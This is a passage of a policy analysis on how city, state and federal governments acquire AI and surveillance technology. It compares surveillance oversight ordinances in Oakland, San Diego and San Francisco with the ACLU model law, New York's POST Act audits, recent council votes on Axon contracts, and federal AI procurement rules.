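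Whether better AI gives suppliers more power depends on how much their models differ in capability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for federal users, so an agency can threaten to switch. If one company's models became far better than the rest, that threat would not be credible. Whether or not one company pulls ahead, O'Keefe and colleagues expect the president to gain more power than Congress, because a single leader can direct AI systems faster than a divided legislature can agree on how to control them.

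### The case for moving faster

People who want governments to acquire AI more quickly can also appeal to the public interest. Suppose a benefits office decides 5,000 claims a month and could decide 7,000 with AI. If it waits three months for a council vote, 6,000 people wait longer for an answer. They are unlikely to attend the council meeting, and nobody records the delay as a harm caused by oversight.

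The French inspectors made this case in detail in the same report that criticized the BriefCam purchases. Duthe and colleagues concluded that police now need software to get through the video they collect. They urged the national police to let investigators use BriefCam again immediately, because the suspension was likely to harm criminal cases. They also argued that the ordinary process for authorizing such systems is too slow for experiments, and proposed a lighter one with fixed protections for civil liberties.

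The inspectors' findings also support using trials to avoid waste. The two forces bought an expensive product without formally stating what they needed it for, then used it so rarely that the inspectors questioned whether it was worth the money. They blamed the low use mostly on officers not knowing the software existed. A short trial with a few investigative units might have revealed the problem before the forces paid for more licenses.

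Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, argues that leaving its staff work unchanged "represents a dangerous failure to adapt". In one of his examples, an assignment reached his desk weeks late because several offices had received it by mistake. Software with a record of each office's responsibilities could have sent it to the right place. But the assigned project had serious flaws at every stage, including that it depended on technology that did not exist, and Canter thinks too much automation would probably just have made a bad idea look official. He wants agencies to automate routine steps and keep a named person responsible for each task.

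Even Forethought, which wants strict rules for military and police AI, accepts that rules can slow adoption and that a democracy also has to keep up with foreign rivals.

Supporters of faster acquisition can add that a legislature can stay in control without voting on every product, by authorizing a type of experiment in advance and setting an end date. The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) explains that France's parliament did this for the 2024 Olympics, when it let police test AI that analyzes live video at large events until March 31, 2025. Members could debate the technology before police used it.

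Legislators can also delegate the choice and hold hearings later. That works well when a mistake is easy to reverse and someone is likely to report it, but less well for surveillance, where the people affected may not know about the system. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise objects to relying on audit logs because they record misuse without preventing it, and cites officers who used location databases to stalk former partners.

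The hardest objection for supporters of more votes to answer is that legislators may not understand what they are voting on. *Policing's Information Problem* argues that elected officials generally defer to the police, partly from trust and partly from fear of the police lobby, and that they lack the information to judge whether a policy makes the public safer. Oakland's council, which reviewed its surveillance center in two minutes, fits that description. The article mainly proposes encouraging wide use of cost-benefit analysis, which would improve a vote but could also inform an official who decides alone.

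These objections are strongest for office tools, which an agency can test and drop with little harm to anyone else, and weaker for systems used to choose whom the police investigate. A council that learns a year late that a transcription tool works badly can cancel the subscription, but canceling a face-matching system does nothing for someone who has already spent a week in jail because of a false match.

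## Which rules close the gap, and do they work?

A vote before police start using a system can prevent harm that a later hearing cannot undo. Oakland, San Diego and San Francisco have each passed a surveillance oversight ordinance, which requires the elected council to approve surveillance technology before a city agency acquires or uses it. All three ordinances cover gifts and free equipment as well as purchases. San Diego and San Francisco later loosened theirs. San Francisco's auditor found in 2025 that city agencies were still using 31 older technologies without approved policies.

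### The model law, clause by clause

The three ordinances share much of their structure with a model law, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024). Under the model, an agency needs a public hearing and the council's approval before it does any of these things:

- seek money or accept donations for new surveillance technology
- acquire or borrow the technology, "whether or not that acquisition is made through the exchange of monies"
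- use any surveillance technology, or share its data, in a way the council has not approved
- ask for proposals, or make an agreement with anyone else, to acquire, share or use the technology or its data

This definition would have covered most of the local cases above. "Borrowing" includes Axon's free pilot in Los Angeles and Flock's loan after the Palisades fire. Palantir's gift to New Orleans would have needed a vote as a donation, because the model counts predictive policing software as surveillance technology. San Diego's police would have had to seek the council's approval before first using streetlight video. A French-style update that added facial recognition would need approval as a new use.

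Project NOLA is a harder case. It had no formal contract with the city, so a court might not find an agreement between the group and the police department. A resident would probably have to argue that officers who relied on the alerts were using the technology without approval.

The agency must publish two documents for at least 21 days before the hearing. An impact report explains how the technology works, where the agency will use it, what it costs and how it could harm people's rights. A use policy lists the permitted and forbidden uses, who may receive the data and how long the agency keeps it. The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no group will bear a disproportionate burden.

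The agency therefore has to win a majority, whereas opponents of the Los Angeles pilot needed two-thirds to stop it. Agencies also need a majority to keep using older systems. They must submit these for approval within 120 days of the law taking effect, and switch off any that the council has not approved 180 days after that.

Once a year the agency reports how it used each technology, whom it shared data with, what complaints it received and what it spent. The council then decides again whether the benefits justify the costs. It would at least discuss a free pilot that ran past its end date.

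Under the ACLU model, anyone can sue over a violation, even someone the technology never recorded. A court can order the agency to stop, exclude evidence from a trial and make the city pay the winner's legal fees. An official who knowingly breaks the law can be fined up to $2,500 per violation. Another clause forbids the city to buy surveillance data from a company or to give a company the city's own data in return for something.

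### What the three cities adopted, and what they took out

The table compares the texts after the amendments of 2021 in Oakland and 2024 in the other two cities.

| | Oakland | San Diego | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and free technology | Vote first | Vote first | Vote first, except for a one-year head start for police |
| Agreements with outside operators | Vote on written or continuing agreements | No separate vote | Vote, including on oral agreements for regular data |
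| Technology already in use | May continue until the council decides | Exempt from review until September 2026 | May continue until the board decides |
| Who can sue | Anyone | People affected, for money only | People affected, after 30 days' notice |

Oakland mostly kept its law intact. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) banned predictive policing and widened an existing ban on facial recognition to cover other ways of identifying people from a distance. It also exempted agencies from returning to the council for technology with an approved policy. A citizens' privacy commission reviews each proposal first, but the council can go ahead if the review takes more than 90 days.

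San Diego passed its ordinance in August 2022, after the dispute over its streetlight cameras. A year later the council extended the grace period for existing technology from one year to four. The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) then removed the clause requiring a vote on agreements to acquire, share or use surveillance technology. It also removed the right of any resident to ask a court to stop a violation. People affected by the technology can still sue for damages, but the city first gets 30 days to fix the problem, and they can recover no more than $15,000 in legal fees.

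The mayor proposed the changes to clarify the law and fix "unintended administrative consequences", a reasonable aim because the original definition could slow routine purchases. But the amended text also exempts software that the police use to analyze data from approved or exempted surveillance technology. If the council approves ordinary cameras, the police could argue that they don't need another vote to add AI that searches the footage. Opponents could reply that the cameras' use policy never mentioned this AI, and that a contract that expands a technology's capabilities still needs review. The ordinance does not settle which reading is right.

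San Diego's process for older systems may also be slow. An advisory board ranks the systems by their likely effect on civil rights, and staff must then send the board at least one a month. At that minimum pace, a list of 60 technologies would take five years.

San Francisco's rules, as republished by American Legal Publishing, go further than the others on private operators. An agency needs approval for any oral or written agreement under which an outsider "regularly provides" data from its own surveillance technology. This wording comes closest to describing Project NOLA's alerts. But in March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new technology for a year before they submit a policy, and then keep using it unless the elected Board of Supervisors votes it down. This reverses the ordinance's intent, which was to make the police get approval first. The police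 could start and finish a free six-month pilot before they had to submit a policy to the board.

The board itself made further cuts that December, by 10 votes to none. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024) amendments require agencies to report every two years instead of every year. Agencies no longer have to list the outsiders they shared data with or what the technology cost. This saves staff time, but it removed the data-sharing entries less than a year before the immigration searches of Flock's network became a national dispute. The board also added one check, a public count every six months of technologies still waiting for a policy.

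All three cities also let police receive information from outsiders. Oakland and San Diego state that nothing in their ordinances stops a person from giving police evidence from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation. A shopkeeper should not need the council's permission to give police video of a robbery. But Lagarde described his calls to New Orleans police in much the same way, so the operator of a network that scans every face on a street could claim the same exception. A better clause would exempt a single tip but apply the ordinance to standing arrangements and requests from officers. Oakland partly does this for facial recognition, because its ban lets staff receive a match only if they did not ask for it.

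Palo Alto, California's *Surveillance and Privacy Protection Ordinance* (2018) requires the city council to approve contracts "of any type and any amount" for new surveillance technology, even where it has otherwise let officials approve smaller contracts. A similar rule in London would have sent the Met's £489,999 pilot to elected members.

### Do city agencies comply?

The most detailed audit comes from San Francisco, where the Office of the Controller's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that the city had approved policies for 53 technologies by August 2024. But 31 technologies that agencies were already using when the law passed in 2019 still had none, and 22 of these belonged to the police, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. Agencies could miss the original deadline of December 2019 without consequence because the ordinance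 let them keep using each technology until the board made a decision, whereas the ACLU's model would have made them stop.

Staffing was part of the problem. San Francisco gave no extra money to the committee that runs the process, so the process had one full-time employee. San Jose, a somewhat larger city nearby, had four full-time employees and one part-time employee working on privacy and AI. No office in San Francisco was responsible for checking whether agencies followed the rules after approval. Agencies reported complaints and emergency uses themselves. Police filed two of their six reports on emergency uses late, one by 45 days.

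The auditors also read annual reports on 12 technologies. All had arrived on time, but some contained almost nothing. The fire department's entire account of its drone use was "The technology has been used according to policy". The police reported how many alerts their gunshot detectors had produced but did not analyze how accurate the alerts were. San Jose's equivalent report for 2023 classified 270 alerts, 64 percent as real gunshots and 19 percent as false alarms. A council can use figures like these to decide whether to renew a contract.

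The audit is good evidence that an agency can meet a reporting deadline without telling the board anything useful. It does not show what share of all reports were poor, because the 12 reports were a convenience sample.

Some technologies are exempt from the process. California law limits a city's power over its district attorney and sheriff. In San Francisco, the district attorney had exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22 by certifying that the ordinance would obstruct their work. GPS tracking therefore needs an approved policy when the police use it but not when the sheriff does. Yet a device that anonymously counts park visitors must go through the full process.

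The Controller recommended matching the scrutiny to the risk, as San Jose does, where a privacy office can approve low-risk uses quickly and only high-risk uses go to the city council. The Board of Supervisors rejected the recommendation, arguing that the city already took risk into account in practice and that equal treatment promoted consistency. San Jose's approach looks better suited to AI, because it would let staff approve a park counter quickly but send a free face-matching trial to the council. Its weakness is that city staff decide which uses count as high-risk, so a system might never reach the council if staff label it low-risk by mistake or for convenience.

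A right to sue can help when officials ignore a deadline. In June 2023 the advocacy group Secure Justice wrote to San Francisco's police about the missing policies, and in July 2024 it began legal action. More than a year later, 22 police technologies still lacked policies. People also need to know that a technology exists before they can sue over it, and New Orleans residents did not know about Palantir's for most of its six years there.

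### New York's law requires disclosure without a vote

New York City chose a weaker rule that doesn't require the city council to vote on the technology. Its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, covering ten subjects such as data sharing and effects on protected groups. An inspector general within the city's Department of Investigation audits the policies every year. The act also covers free and donated tools, because its definition depends on whether the police operate the technology or direct its use. A private operator like Project NOLA could fall outside the act.

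The first audit, in November 2022, found the policies too thin for the inspector general to analyze fully, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The second looked at five technologies the police introduced in 2023, including a robot dog, a security robot and a GPS tracker that officers attach to fleeing cars. The police had not written a new policy for any of them, but had added notes to old policies for four and covered the dog under an existing one. The Brennan Center's *NYPD Continues to Dodge Surveillance Transparency Laws* (2024) concluded that the police were again withholding information.

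A third audit covered drones. The head of the department testified that the police had left several of the drones' capabilities out of their policy and had inaccurately described how flights were supervised (citymeetings.nyc, *Findings from DOI's 2024 report on NYPD's drone program*, 2025). The police accepted or had already carried out all ten of that audit's recommendations, but rejected two of the seven from the audit of the five new technologies (Lau, *NYPD accepts majority of oversight recommendations*, 2025).

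The audits had limited effect until the council changed the law. In May 2025 it required a separate policy for each distinct technology, and in February 2026 the police rewrote all their policies. As a result, five of those seven recommendations have been fully carried out, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). The police also acted on eight recommendations from 2022 they had previously rejected, including one to explain in writing how officers may alter a photograph before a facial recognition search.

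Public disclosure in New York therefore improved, but it took almost six years and a second law. These audits provide no evidence that disclosure stopped the police from acquiring any technology. The audits may also be slowing. The inspector general issued two investigative reports in 2025, and neither was a general review of POST Act compliance, though one examined the policy for the police gang database. The inspector general left in December 2025, and Hoodline (2026) reported that even with its vacancies filled, the office would have about one investigator for every 2,400 officers.

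### Does a vote change the outcome?

Councils often approve the technology when asked. On December 3, 2026, Fresno's council voted unanimously for a $26.6 million agreement with Axon that includes 88 license plate readers. Residents had campaigned for almost a year against the Flock cameras that Axon's will replace, and they raised the same concerns about the new ones. Council member Mike Karbassi said he could not "take away a tool" that police had long relied on to solve crimes (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

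The council attached a condition that it must vote on an ordinance setting standards for the plate readers before anyone switches them on. Members had postponed an earlier draft in November, and two of them then held a public meeting to revise it. Residents didn't stop the cameras, but they gained some influence over the rules.

Sacramento's council set more specific terms on November 17, 2026, when it approved a $17.7 million Axon contract on condition that the city owns all the data and Axon does not use it to train AI. The conditions also forbid automatic sharing with other agencies or federal authorities without a verified investigation, and require the city to delete data on a fixed schedule. If Axon refuses these terms, the contract returns to the council. "We don't have to accept a master contract just because it's given to us," council member Lisa Kaplan said in Wu (2026), *Sacramento's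 Axon contract buys body cams, AI analysis and more*.

The Los Angeles council could only veto Axon's free pilot, but Sacramento's council members could bargain because the contract needed their approval. How much they gained depends on the final contract, since the city still had to negotiate the terms with Axon, including the data retention period.

The Fresno and Sacramento councils each voted on plate readers as part of a package. Fresno's package also includes an AI system that handles routine calls to the police, and Sacramento's includes body cameras and Tasers. A member who objected only to the plate readers would have had to delay equipment that officers use every day. An ordinance that requires a separate policy for each technology makes it easier to refuse one part.

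Some councils do say no. Seattle's council ordered the city's park cameras removed after a trial. Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's Flock contract in May 2025. That October, however, the mayor extended it for five months. The council had a vote on paid contracts, but this extension was free and did not require its approval.

The number of refusals also understates the effect of requiring a vote, because an agency may avoid proposing something it expects to be voted down. The Alameda officer who warned Clearview of "an uphill battle" over a paid contract expected such a defeat. The prospect of a vote seems to have discouraged the purchase, but police there kept using the free version.

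Nobody has compared similar cities with and without these ordinances to see whether they end up with different technology. Cities that pass them probably already had more critics of surveillance, so a simple comparison would mislead. The cases support the narrower conclusion that a required vote lets members set terms and sometimes refuse.

### What applies to federal agencies?

City ordinances do not bind federal agencies, which follow instructions from the White House. In April 2025, the president's budget office issued Memorandum M-25-22 on how agencies should buy AI. Their contracts must forbid suppliers to train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Agencies must also protect themselves against being locked in to one supplier, for example with terms that let them move their data to another supplier and make prices clear. The memo does not cover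 national security systems or common products with AI built in, such as word processors.

These rules address several of the problems with the $1 chatbot deals, but they took effect about six months after the memo, too late for the first deals in August 2025. They also work through contract terms, which agencies can agree to without Congress's approval. A later administration could withdraw the memo without a vote, as this one did with its predecessor's.

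In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard AI clause for the catalog agencies use to order the chatbots. The draft would bar suppliers from training on government data and let agencies use a supplier's model for any lawful government purpose. Because the clause would be part of the catalog, it would apply even to a $1 order. But it would also extend the policy Hegseth had imposed on military suppliers to civilian agencies, removing some of the limits suppliers place on the use of their models without asking Congress to replace them.

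The federal rule closest to a city's rule on donations requires the Department of Homeland Security to get Congress's permission before it accepts most gifts. Congress could extend that rule to other agencies, perhaps only for AI they use to make decisions about individuals. A rule that covered every free tool would overwhelm the appropriations committees with requests about products such as transcription software.

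The 2026 defense proposals focus on how the Pentagon uses AI and what its suppliers report. The Senate committee's limits on autonomous weapons would apply to both prototypes and purchased systems, but they would not require Congress to approve an agreement first. Congress could lower the $500 million threshold for advance notice. A $100 million threshold would have required the Pentagon to notify Congress before signing all four of the July 2025 AI agreements, if each had the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Congress could also require notice based on intended use, which would cover even a low-cost prototype for choosing targets.

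### Matching the remedy to the route

No single rule covers every route. A city ordinance works well against free pilots and donations but does not apply to a federal prototype. It covers purchased data only if its definition includes data as well as equipment, as San Diego's does by counting the data and reports that surveillance technology produces. A data center built in exchange for land and electricity is not surveillance technology, so it needs a different remedy, such as a published statement of what each side contributes and receives.

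In the table, "partly" means that the rule reaches some versions of the route or depends on how a court reads it.

| Remedy | Free pilot | Donation | Private operator | Purchased data | Payment in kind | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote on surveillance technology at any price | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Council vote on regular data from outsiders, as in San Francisco | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
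| Ban on trading for surveillance data, as in the ACLU model | No | No | Only if the city pays | Yes | If the city pays in data | No |
| Published policies and audits, as in New York | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Advance permission for gifts to federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Federal ban on obtaining data for "anything of value" | No | No | Only if the agency pays | Yes | If the agency receives data | No |
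| Statement of the land, power, data and computing exchanged | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Earlier notice to Congress, based on use as well as price | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
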